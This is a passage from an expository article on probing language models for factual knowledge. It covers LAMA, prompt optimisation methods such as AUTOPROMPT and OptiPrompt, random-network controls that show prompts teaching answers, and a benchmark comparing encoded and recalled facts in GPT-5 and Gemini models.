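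| Relation | Hand-written prompt | Score | KL | Mined prompt | Score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | "x used to work in y" | 11.0 | 19.07 | "x was born in y" | 40.3 | 2.21 |
| Instance of | "x is a y" | 30.2 | 22.98 | "x is a small y" | 52.6 | 13.98 |
| Citizenship | "x is y citizen" | 0.0 | 24.67 | "x returned to y" | 43.6 | 6.32 |

The prompt "x was born in y" nearly quadruples the score for where people worked, even though it is about birthplace. It makes BERT more likely to answer with large cities, where people in the test set often worked. Some correct answers may also come from stored birthplaces. If BERT stores that a painter was born in Paris, and the painter also worked there, its answer is counted as knowledge of the workplace. That answer depends on the particular person, but a birthplace would be the wrong answer for anyone who had moved away.

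The citizenship example is less convincing. The team interpreted all three examples as prompts fitting the test set, but the hand-written prompt "x is y citizen" calls for an adjective such as "French", while the answer key has "France", so it could hardly have scored above zero. Any prompt that allowed a country's name would have scored higher, so some of the gain may well come from eliciting knowledge the model already had.

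### Where the correct answers come from

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) asked whether BERT picks an object merely because it often appears near the subject. They counted how often subjects, objects and phrases occur together in BERT's training text. Then they compared the object that appears most often with each subject to the next most frequent one, using sentences with the same wording and adjusting for how often the pairs occurred. They included sentences that express a different relation, or even the opposite one. In one of their examples, the model completes "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France".

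BERT-base was 18.5 percentage points more likely to answer with an object if that object was the one that appeared most often with the subject. The increase was 12.4 points if the object was the one that appeared most often with the template's wording, whatever the subject, and only 3.0 points if BERT had seen the exact sentence in training. For networks with random weights, the effect of appearing most often with the subject was close to zero, as expected. These estimates assume that the study's causal diagram leaves out nothing important, which nobody can check.

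The averages combine relations with very different effects. Across 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, the effect of the subject's companion was about 58 points for "capital of" and for manufacturers, but only 2 points for place of birth. The effect of the template's wording was about 50 points for musical genre, and Xu and colleagues note that "jazz" is the answer to more than 70% of LAMA's genre facts. BERT beats the majority answer by the widest margin on the capital-city relations. Much of that success seems to come from an association between the two names, which is specific to the subject but need not include the relation between them.

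In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) individually examined 1,209 correct answers that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave on a test set often used to study how models recall facts. Earlier studies had assumed that the model recalled all of these. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts, such as inferring that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. They also judged that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because few people look up the subjects on Wikipedia. The two groups may overlap, so we can't add them. For the 510, they showed only that a shortcut was available, so the model may also store Lindgren's birthplace.

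They also asked about people they had invented. No model can store facts about these people, but GPT-2 XL gave thousands of answers that stayed among its top three across at least five paraphrases of the question. Consistency across paraphrases therefore does not prove that a model has stored a fact, because an invented Korean-sounding name suggests Korea however the question is worded.

Guessing and recall seem to work differently inside the network. Saynova and colleagues disrupted the network's processing of the subject, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. When the model had probably memorised the fact, restoring the middle layers at the subject's last token had the most effect. This peak was missing for guesses and shortcuts. A small classifier trained on these measurements could distinguish guesses, shortcuts, recall and text that states no fact.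 It was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The labels came from the team's own filters, so the classifier would have learned any mistakes in them.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) makes the stronger claim that BERT's knowledge is "mainly based on guessing". Its evidence is that BERT, though trained on Wikipedia, scores about ten points higher on LAMA when it can also look up Wikipedia passages. This shows that BERT fails to give many facts it has read, but not whether its correct answers are guesses.

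### The any-prompt score

Correct guesses add up quickly when a probe allows several attempts at each fact. Jiang and colleagues report an "oracle" score, which counts a fact as correct if any one of about forty prompts makes the model rank the right object first. BERT-base scores 52.6% and BERT-large 56.1%, compared with 39.6% and 43.9% for the weighted prompts. Jiang and colleagues present the oracle score as an upper bound on what these prompts could achieve if combined perfectly, not as an estimate of knowledge. But if every correct answer showed a stored fact, the score would be the best lower bound available, and BERT-base would store at least 52.6% of the facts.

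The five most common answers for each relation cover 48.0% of the facts in LAMA. If each relation had five prompts, and each prompt produced a different one of these answers regardless of the subject, a network that stored no facts would have an any-prompt score of 48.0%.

Real prompts are not that extreme, but they don't need to be. If $n$ prompts each have an independent chance $g$ of guessing a fact, the chance that at least one succeeds is

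$$1-(1-g)^n.$$

If a model has a $g=0.02$ chance of guessing the right answer on each prompt, and the guesses are independent, it has a 55% chance of guessing right on at least one of $n=40$ prompts. A model tends to make the same guesses across prompts for the same relation, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above the guess rate of any single prompt. Using more prompts also brings out more stored facts, and the any-prompt score can't separate these from correct guesses.

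When Jiang and colleagues rewrote their prompts word by word to fit the example facts, the share of facts the model got right with at least one prompt rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but the score of the best single prompt fell from 31.9% to 30.2%. The first score may have risen only because the new prompts led the model to guess more varied answers.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, recommend averaging over prompts instead of looking for the best one. They make a causal argument that the same habits of language shape a model's training text and a tester's prompts, so a model can do well because the prompt happens to resemble its training text. BERT-large's score on languages spoken ranged from 3.9% to 65.4% across prompts with the same meaning. The name used for the subject also matters, as BERT-large gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S."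 but Chicago as the capital of "America".

Their remedy is to average results over a sample of several prompts and several names for each subject. To test it, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of relations. The most common overall ranking came up in 68.5% of the selections with averaging, compared with 25.5% using LAMA's original prompts and names. Averaging makes comparisons more stable and avoids picking out the prompts with the luckiest guesses, but it doesn't remove the guesses. If every prompt leads BERT to infer French from the name Jean, BERT will still get credit for that answer.

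### Counting each answer once

Macro-averaged accuracy reduces the reward for common answers. It is the per-answer score that Jiang and colleagues report alongside the ordinary one. If a relation has $m$ distinct correct answers, and the model gets $c_o$ of the $n_o$ facts with answer $o$ right, its score for that relation is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{o=1}^{m}\frac{c_o}{n_o}.$$

Suppose that 60 people in a test set speak French, 20 speak Italian and 20 speak Spanish. A system that always answers "French" is right 60% of the time. Its macro-averaged score, which is the mean of its accuracy on each language, is only 33%, because it gets 100% on French and 0% on the other two. With $m$ languages, a system that always gives the same one would score $1/m$.

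On LAMA, macro-averaging increases BERT-base's lead over the majority answer from 9 points to almost 21. This is good evidence that BERT does more than repeat the most common answer, since it also gets many of the less common ones right.

A high macro-averaged score doesn't show that BERT stores the facts. A system that infers people's native languages from their names will get Italian, Swedish and Japanese right as well as French, so it will score well too. So will a system that copies "Fiat" out of "Fiat Multipla". Macro-averaging also makes the score noisier. LAMA has about 830 facts and 151 distinct answers per relation, and French is the answer to more than half of the native-language facts, so some answers must have very few facts. One lucky guess on a rare answer can count for as much as hundreds of correct answers on a common one.

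The any-prompt score for BERT-base falls from 52.6% to 38.0% with macro-averaging. Five constant answers would score at most 11%. Forty different ones might get closer to 38.0%, because they would cover about a quarter of the distinct answers in a relation of average size.

### Whether a good guess is knowledge

One objection is that guessing a birthplace from a name requires knowledge. Somebody who had never heard of Italy could not infer that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome. Elazar and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that a good model should make an educated guess when a fact is missing from the training text, and that the link between Italian names and Italian cities is a sensible basis for one.

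This is knowledge of a regularity. The model has learned from text about many people how names, languages and places tend to go together, without necessarily retaining anything about Fermi. This knowledge is in the weights just as a stored fact is, and it explains why all five of BERT-large's top answers for Conti's birthplace were Italian cities.

A model that relies on a pattern instead of a stored fact gets the exceptions wrong. Daniel Ceccaldi has an Italian-sounding name but speaks French, so a model that guesses from the name would answer Italian. It would give the same answer for an invented person with a similar name. A stored fact would give the right answer for Ceccaldi himself, which is what people want when they look something up.

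Elazar and colleagues add that missing information does little to justify BERT's reliance on names in LAMA, because LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, which BERT was trained on. They argue that an answer based on a name there does not express a memorised fact. That is a reasonable description of the answer, but the fact might still be in the weights, as Tretiak's position, "goaltender", seems to have been.

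The ordinary score, which counts correct guesses, is enough for someone who only wants to know how often a model will be right about people like those in the test set. It misleads a tester who treats it as the share of facts the model stores, or who expects the same accuracy for people whose names suggest the wrong answer.

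## How optimised prompts can teach

The third premise of the lower-bound argument is that the prompt carries no information about the answers. A hand-written template nearly satisfies this premise. An optimised prompt may not, because a program has chosen or trained it to get as many correct answers as possible on a set of example facts. Researchers assumed that this optimisation was harmless as long as none of the examples appeared in the test. Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption by tuning prompts for a network with random weights, which had never processed any text. The network then answered about one test fact in six correctly.

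### Searching for words

AUTOPROMPT, a method from Shin and colleagues, builds a prompt from the subject's name, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the gap. The trigger tokens all start as the blank symbol. A program then replaces them one at a time to make the correct objects of the example facts more probable.

Testing all 30,000 tokens in every position would take too long, so the program estimates which ones are worth trying. BERT-base receives each token as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The gradient is a calculation of how the log probability of the correct answer would change if each of those numbers moved slightly. For a candidate token with embedding $\mathbf{w}$, the estimated benefit of swapping it in is

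$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\nabla \log P(o\mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $o$ is the correct object and the gradient refers to the embedding of the token under replacement. (This leaves out a term that is the same for every candidate.) The program takes the tokens with the highest estimates, runs the model on each of them, keeps the best one and moves on.

Shin and colleagues used up to 1,000 example facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. They used 80% of these facts to search for prompts and the rest to pick the final prompt. BERT-base scored 42.9% with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven, compared with 31.1% with the hand-written prompts. The researchers concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested.

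The prompts are hard to interpret. The one for a player's position is "X ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ___". Its sports words might cue BERT for the kind of answer required, or they might just make one particular position more probable.

A second test by Shin and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that tuning does more than bring out stored facts. They held out part of their own collection of facts as a new test set, so the test facts came from the same source as the examples used for tuning. The tuned prompts' lead over the hand-written ones grew from 12 points to 19. If tuning only brought out stored facts, there would be no obvious reason for it to help more when the test facts resemble the examples. The two test sets may differ in other ways, though.

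### Training vectors

Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. BERT turns every token into an embedding anyway, so a tester can feed it embeddings that don't correspond to any token. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts $m$ such vectors where the words of a template would go. It trains them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every number a little in the direction that makes the correct answers more probable. For each relation, the training minimises the loss

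$$\text{loss}(v_1,\dots,v_m)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(o_i\mid s_i,v_1,\dots,v_m),$$

where $N$ is the number of example facts, $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and object of the $i$-th one, and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the trained vectors. The loss would be zero if BERT gave every correct object a probability of 1. BERT's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The examples came from Shin and colleagues, with 800 per relation for training and 200 for development. Five vectors with random starting values scored 47.6% and ten scored 48.1%. The best version started from the embeddings of the words in the hand-written template and scored 48.6%.

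| Prompts for BERT-base | Two capital-city relations | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| AUTOPROMPT, five tokens | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt, best version | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

(AUTOPROMPT's 42.2% is slightly below the published 42.9%, probably because the two teams restricted BERT to different vocabularies.)

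OptiPrompt keeps its large lead on LAMA-UHN, so names that hint at the answer don't explain all of it. But common answers are as frequent in LAMA-UHN as in LAMA, and a system that always gives the majority answer scores 23.8% there.

The exceptions are the two relations about capital cities, where both kinds of tuned prompt do worse than the hand-written ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that very few prompts bring out capitals well and that a search is unlikely to find them. Countries also rarely share a capital, so these relations have no common answer for a prompt to favour. Tuning therefore brought no gain in the one category where the examples reveal almost nothing about the test answers.

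### How much a prompt can carry

Earlier, we saw that choosing one prompt out of 40 can pass on at most 5.3 bits of information. The same calculation works for the newer methods. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry at most

$$5\times\log_2 30{,}000\approx 74\text{ bits}.$$

Five vectors contain $5\times768=3{,}840$ real numbers, or about 123,000 bits if the computer stores each number in 32 bits.

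| Prompt | Most it can carry per relation |
|---|---|
| Best of 40 candidates | 5.3 bits |
| Five tokens | about 74 bits |
| Five vectors | 3,840 numbers, or about 123,000 bits |

For comparison, identifying one of the roughly 151 distinct answers for a LAMA relation takes up to $\log_2 151$, or 7.2 bits, and storing the answers to all of the relation's facts takes about 6,000 bits. A five-token prompt has room for only about ten answers, while five vectors in theory have more than enough room for the whole list.

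Trained vectors can use much of this capacity in practice. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training one input vector so that a language model with fixed weights reproduces a text of up to 1,568 tokens. Larger models reproduced longer texts, so BERT-base might manage far less. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring how accessible a behaviour is by the number of trained vectors needed to produce it, so a behaviour that needs only one is "trivially accessible" to the model. But one vector can convey a lot of information, so a short prompt doesn't prove that the model contributed most of the answer.

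Held-out facts are therefore missing from a trained prompt because the training program never had them, not because the prompt lacks room. If Conti's birthplace is neither among the training examples nor in BERT's weights, tuning cannot put it in the prompt.

A prompt can still produce the right answer without containing the fact. Specifying a majority answer among the 21,000 words BERT can choose from takes about 14 bits, roughly what one token can carry. Specifying a link between a word in the subject's name and an object, such as "football" and FIFA, takes about 29 bits. Either can produce correct answers for hundreds of test facts, and a program can learn both from examples about other subjects.

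### Predicting the answers without a language model

To find out whether the examples contain such regularities, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple predictors to them. Neither used a language model.

The first, the class prior, always gives the most common object among the examples for the relation. It scores 17.3% on LAMA, below the 22.0% for the majority answer, because that object is not always the most common one in the test set.

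The second, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. For a name with the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it picks the object $o$ with the highest value of

$$P(o\mid r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid o).$$

The first factor is the object's share of the examples for relation $r$. The others measure how often each word of the name occurs in examples with that object. The classifier adds one to every count, so a word that never occurs with an object in the examples doesn't rule that object out.

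| Relations | Class prior | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Two capital-city relations | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Many-to-one | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| Many-to-many | 11.0 | 21.8 |
| All | 17.3 | 24.6 |
| *Member of* only | 2.2 | 59.6 |
| *Manufacturer* only | 8.9 | 62.0 |

For "member of", the classifier seems to learn that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA. For manufacturers, it learns that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

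These scores undermine the assumption behind testing on held-out facts, which is that the training facts don't help predict them. Knowing the native languages of a thousand other people helps predict the next person's if most of them are French speakers. In the test set, French is the answer to 60% of the facts about native languages, and Antarctica is the answer to 72% of those about continents.

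### Prompting a network with random weights

The examples could contain these regularities without prompts being able to exploit them. To check, Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts in the usual way on two damaged copies of BERT-base as controls. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers. In the other, they replaced only the embeddings, so the inner layers kept their pretrained weights but received vectors unrelated to the words' meanings.

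These are the average scores over the 41 relations:

| Prompts | Pretrained BERT-base | Random embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPROMPT | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |

A network with random weights stores no facts, so all of its correct answers must come from the examples or from luck. OptiPrompt scores 16.6% on such a network, and 15.9 points of that come from majority answers. Even random weights pass some signal from the prompt to the gap, so training can adjust the prompt's vectors until that signal puts the same answer first for every subject.

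The languages-spoken relation doesn't fit this description. OptiPrompt scores 25.3% on it with the random network, but only 7.3 points come from the majority answer. With OptiPrompt, the network answers English for some people and French for others. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two answers are mixed at random or depend on clues in the names.

With random embeddings, links between names and objects contribute more to the scores. OptiPrompt scores 45.8% on "member of", where always giving the majority answer would score only 2.2%, and 42.8% on "applies to jurisdiction", where it would score 8.0%. Each word in this control still has its own vector, though an arbitrary one, so a prompt can learn to connect the vector for "football" with FIFA.

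Optimising a prompt doesn't capture everything that can be learned from the examples. When Zhong and colleagues trained the networks on the examples, rather than only a prompt, scores rose to 21.0% for the network with all weights random and 25.8% for the one with random embeddings.

### One answer for every subject

AUTOPROMPT's score of zero on the random network might suggest that its gains on the real BERT are all elicitation. But on the real BERT, its prompts produce the majority answer more than 95% of the time for six relations:

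| Relation | Prompt found by AUTOPROMPT | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___" | jazz |
| Position played | "X played colors skier ↔ defensive ___" | midfielder |
| Occupation | "X supporters studied politicians musician turned ___" | politician |
| Employer | "X 1987adeNBC computing succeeded ___" | IBM |
| Instrument | "X playingdrum concertoative electric ___" | piano |
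| Position held | "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___" | bishop |

With the last prompt, BERT answers "bishop" for every test fact. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning from their prompts proper nouns and the correct answers to the examples. "Consecrated" is neither, but BERT has learned from its training text that the word goes with bishops. A random network has no such association, so the same word would not have this effect. The control can therefore badly underestimate how much a prompt teaches the pretrained model.

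Shin and colleagues noted that "the prompts often just increase the likelihood of the majority label" and suggested balancing the answers among the examples.

Even the mildest kind of tuning can have this effect. The hand-written template for the position someone held is "X has the position of ___", and Jiang and colleagues selected "X has the position of a ___" instead. Adding "a" raises the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test set were bishops. The score, which is the share of correct answers, doubles from 8.0% to 16.1%. Even if every correct answer were "bishop", more than two thirds of the "bishop" answers would be wrong.

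Even with the subject hidden, a prompt favours some answer. Always giving that answer scored 5.2% with the hand-written prompts, and it scores higher with tuned ones. Xu and colleagues measured 6.4% for the prompts of Jiang and colleagues, 13.5% for AUTOPROMPT and 16.5% for OptiPrompt. The OptiPrompt figure is almost the same as OptiPrompt's score on the random network, although Xu and colleagues used the pretrained BERT and let it choose only among answers of the right type.

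### Easy and hard facts

To estimate how much of each score could come from the examples, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three predictors gets it right after training on the examples. The predictors are the Naive Bayes classifier and the two damaged networks, trained in full. There are 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

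| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AUTOPROMPT | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

From the hand-written prompts to OptiPrompt, the score rises by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 points on hard ones. Multiplying by the sizes of the groups shows where the additional correct answers fall:

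$$\frac{0.341\times10{,}546}{0.341\times10{,}546+0.087\times23{,}493}\approx\frac{3{,}596}{5{,}640}\approx 64\%.$$

This is approximate because the published scores are averages over relations, not over facts. Counting the facts relation by relation gives 68%. In the first calculation, 83% of AUTOPROMPT's gain comes from easy facts, which leaves very little evidence that it brings out more stored facts than a hand-written prompt.

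The results for single relations help explain why changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised the score for players' positions so much. This relation has 397 easy facts, which appear to be exactly those whose answer is "midfielder". The paraphrased prompt, whose score matches that of "plays at", gets 56.7% of the easy facts right but only 0.2% of the 555 hard ones. BERT therefore gained almost nothing on players in other positions, as we'd expect if the new wording simply made it more likely to answer "midfielder". AUTOPROMPT gets 100% of the easy facts right and 0% of the hard ones.

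Religion looks different, because much of the improvement there is probably elicitation. The hand-written prompt, which calls for an adjective, gets 1.4% of the hard facts right, while a paraphrase gets 35.6% and OptiPrompt 53.0%. The random networks learned nothing about religion beyond the majority answer, so a prompt that merely favoured that answer would have gained nothing on these facts. Some of the improvement may still come from guesses based on names.

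### What the split leaves open

Zhong and colleagues argue that the gains on hard facts do show elicitation. OptiPrompt beats AUTOPROMPT by 7.4 points on the easy facts and by 6.3 on the hard ones, which suggests to them that it is "both better at learning from training data and better at eliciting facts". They illustrate the claim about eliciting facts with BERT's predictions of where two politicians worked. For Francis Hagerup, BERT predicts London with the hand-written prompt, Copenhagen with AUTOPROMPT and Oslo, the correct answer, with OptiPrompt. For William Lyon Mackenzie King, the predictions are, in the same order, Canada, Montreal and Ottawa, the correct answer.

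The split between easy and hard facts doesn't show that the gain on easy facts is all teaching or that the gain on hard facts is all elicitation.

Easy facts are those that the examples make predictable, but BERT may also store them. The hand-written prompts get 41.5% of the easy facts right without any examples. With these prompts, for instance, BERT correctly gives Jan van Krimpen's native language as Dutch. When a tuned prompt gets another easy fact right, it may have elicited a stored fact instead of teaching the answer. The 64% may therefore be too high an estimate of teaching.

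A fact counts as hard, however, only because three particular predictors got it wrong. Zhong and colleagues say that other methods might predict some of these facts from the examples, so the 64% may also be too low.

The pretrained BERT is probably one of these better methods, because it can combine patterns in the examples with what it learned from text. Suppose the examples teach a prompt to favour capital cities as places of work. BERT may recognise Hagerup as a Scandinavian name and so predict Oslo or Copenhagen. A random network can't do this, because it hasn't learned which names are Scandinavian. The fact would then count as hard, and the correct answer would look like elicitation even if BERT stored nothing about Hagerup. Mackenzie King is a better example for Zhong and colleagues, since his name doesn't suggest Canada.

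The facts about continents show how an optimised prompt can both draw out more knowledge and make guesses more successful. For Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, the hand-written prompt "X is located in ___" produces "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent. OptiPrompt learns from the examples that the answer should be a continent, and the score on the hard facts rises from 3.0% to 50.7%. BERT may well store enough about many of these places to name the right continent, but there are so few continents that even a poorly informed guess will often be correct.

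Some of the gain on hard facts also comes from repairing bad prompts. About 15% of OptiPrompt's extra correct answers on hard facts are in one relation, citizenship, where the hand-written prompt "X is ___ citizen" scores zero. The ordinary English prompt "X is a citizen of ___" gets 31.9% of these facts right, and OptiPrompt gets 39.0%. Improvements like this may well be elicitation, but they are due more to the poor original prompt than to the trained vectors.

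So OptiPrompt's 33.0% on hard facts isn't a lower bound on the share of those facts that BERT stores. But the split does show that most of the improvement is on facts whose answers the examples could have supplied, so the full 17.5-point gain is very weak evidence of additional stored facts.

### The same prompts on balanced answers

A test set with evenly spread answers gives another view of the gain, because favouring a common answer earns almost nothing there. Xu and colleagues compared the prompts on LAMA and on the balanced set WIKI-UNI, before and after subtracting the effect of the prompt from BERT's internal state:

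| Prompts for BERT-base | LAMA | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| AUTOPROMPT | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

OptiPrompt leads the hand-written prompts by 12.6 points on LAMA but only 3.1 on WIKI-UNI. After the subtraction, its lead is under two points on both. Xu and colleagues concluded that the more complex prompts are not much better at retrieving knowledge, though they treat OptiPrompt as a partial exception. On BERT-large, it still leads by 6.4 points on LAMA after the subtraction.

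WIKI-UNI may be somewhat unfair to tuned prompts. The prompts were tuned on examples with unbalanced answers, so they learned to favour answers that are rarely right in the balanced set, and those answers can displace facts that BERT stores. The subtraction should reduce this problem, and a tester could avoid some of it by tuning the prompts on balanced examples.

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar experiments, arguing that researchers had underestimated the factual knowledge in language models. They trained several vector prompts for each relation, learned how much weight to give each one, and scored far higher than earlier methods. They also argued that this knowledge is easy to elicit, because prompts that started from random numbers did nearly as well as those that started from sensible wordings.

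The finding about random starting points doesn't favour elicitation over teaching. If BERT stores the facts and many prompts can retrieve them, training should succeed from almost any starting point. It should also succeed if training mostly adds information to the prompt about which answers are common, since that information comes from the examples and not from the initial wording. Qin and Eisner would need a control, such as a random network, to distinguish between these explanations.

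### Prompts that people can read

Another drawback of trained vectors is that nobody can check what question they encode. Youssef and colleagues concluded in their survey that it was still unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the model, and they recommended work on prompts that people can interpret.

*ReadPrompt* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) proposed finding such prompts by searching for trigger words much as AUTOPROMPT does, but also penalising words to which the model assigns low probability in context. The resulting prompts are not always grammatical, but a person can usually work out what they mean. BERT-base scored 52.8% with them. It scored 48.7% with a second version of the method, which picks whichever of the five best candidates is closest in meaning to the hand-written template.

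Wang and colleagues present the first score as a record, about two points above the best trained vectors, but they seem to compare results from different test sets. Their figure for hand-written prompts, 26.4%, matches the score Shin and colleagues got on a set of facts they collected themselves, while the figures for AUTOPROMPT and OptiPrompt match the published results on LAMA. It is therefore unclear whether readable prompts score higher.

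The more useful result is that people can now see why a prompt scores well:

| Relation | Hand-written prompt | Score | Readable prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass of | "X is a subclass of ___" | 29.0 | "X is a type of ___" | 48.0 |
| Capital of | "X is the capital of ___" | 38.3 | "X has a province called ___" | 58.7 |
| Twin cities | "X and ___ are twin cities" | 2.8 | "X airport flight then to ___" | 12.4 |

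"X is a type of ___" is the same question in more common words, so elicitation plausibly explains the gain. The prompt for capitals beats the correct wording by 20 points, even though it falsely describes the country as a province of its own capital. Wang and colleagues argue that answers to such a prompt shouldn't count as knowledge of the fact. BERT may have learned only that the two names are associated.

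They then tested whether trained vectors rely on the same loose associations. For 11 relations that don't hold in reverse, they swapped the subject and object, so that "Italy is located in ___" became "Europe is located in ___". If the model now answers "Italy", it is connecting the names without regard to the relation. They called the frequency of such answers the confusion rate.

| Prompts for BERT | Correct answers | Confusion rate |
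|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 47.6 | 1.2 |
| Trained vectors, by the method of Qin and Eisner | 71.6 | 25.9 |
| Readable, closest to the hand-written template | 63.3 | 2.8 |

The model was the same each time, so the high confusion rate in the second row comes from the prompts. Training seems to have produced vectors that make the model produce something associated with X, which is often the right answer when the test covers only one direction.

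Wang and colleagues subtract the confusion rate from the score and treat the difference as, to some extent, a lower bound on knowledge. By this measure, the readable prompts score highest, at 60.5%. But the swap test can't detect a prompt that favours the majority answer. Suppose a prompt makes BERT output "French" whatever the name. In the reversed version, the subject is "French", and a person's name would count as confusion. BERT would output "French" again, so the test would record no confusion.

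Readable prompts can teach too. "X has the position of a ___" is good English, but it led BERT to answer "bishop" half the time. A person reading the prompt can confirm that it matches the intended question, but has to look at the answers to see whether it biases the model towards one of them.

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to three larger models, each with 7 billion weights: Meta's LLaMA and two versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna, that were trained further to follow instructions. The three scored between 30.8% and 36.7% with hand-written prompts, and all scored about 58% with readable optimised prompts. Wang and colleagues infer that the models store nearly the same amount of knowledge and that the further training changed only how they respond to wording. This is plausible, given how closely related the models are. But the team tuned all three sets of prompts on examples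 with the same common answers, which could also have brought the scores closer together. They also didn't run the search on a random network to measure how much the search itself could teach.

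## Facts a model stores but does not recall when asked

Tuning a prompt can supply answers the model never stored, as well as bring out those it did, so researchers looking for latent knowledge have turned to other evidence. Some ask a model about the same fact in an easier and a harder way, without tuning anything. If the model answers correctly only when asked the easier way, the fact was presumably in its weights when it failed the harder question too. This is a version of the lower-bound argument, and it still works only if a correct answer shows that the model stores the fact.

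### Two standards for one fact

Calderon and colleagues reached their conclusion about GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with a benchmark called WikiProfile. It contains about 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote several tasks for each one. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again:

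| Task | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, up to "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same opening, then a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Two forward questions | Only a question about the bassist, in the article's wording or in everyday wording | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions | Only a question about the band that Paterson formed, in either wording | Love and Money |

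Calderon and colleagues collected eight responses per task from each of 13 models. They counted a model as succeeding at a task if more than half of its clearly right or wrong responses were right. They counted a fact as encoded if the model succeeded at either of the two tasks that include the Wikipedia text, and as known only if the model succeeded at all four questions without that text.

They ran the questions with and without thinking, in which a model writes out a passage of reasoning before it answers. These are the percentages of facts for some of the models:

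| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. They fail to recall 26–34% without thinking (25–33% in an earlier version of the paper) and 11–12% with it. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but don't otherwise recall. The researchers conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the strongest models.

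### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

"Either of two" is a much easier standard than "all four". Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of tasks of every kind, and its success at one task is independent of its success at the others. Then

$$1-(1-0.9)^2=99\%\ \text{encoded},\qquad 0.9^4\approx 66\%\ \text{known}.$$

This model would seem to have a 33-point recall problem, even though it does equally well with and without the Wikipedia text. GPT-5's actual figures, 95% and 62%, differ by almost the same amount. If the model failed on the same 10% of facts in every task, both figures would be 90% and there would be no gap. So we need to know how much a model's failures on different questions involve the same facts.

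Of the facts that GPT-5 encodes, it answers both forward questions correctly for 82.9% and both reverse questions correctly for 74%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would answer all four correctly for about 61%. The actual share is about 65% (61.6 out of 95.3), so failures in the two directions mostly affect different facts.

We can use these figures to divide up the 35% of encoded facts that GPT-5 supposedly can't recall without thinking:

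| GPT-5 without thinking | Share of encoded facts |
|---|---|
| Both forward questions right, a reverse question wrong | about 18% |
| Both reverse questions right, a forward question wrong | about 9% |
| Wrong in both directions | about 8% |

For more than three quarters of these facts, GPT-5 gives the right answer in at least one direction under both wordings. It can name Paterson when asked about the band, for example, but may be unable to name the band when asked about Paterson. This limitation is much less severe than failing to state the fact at all.

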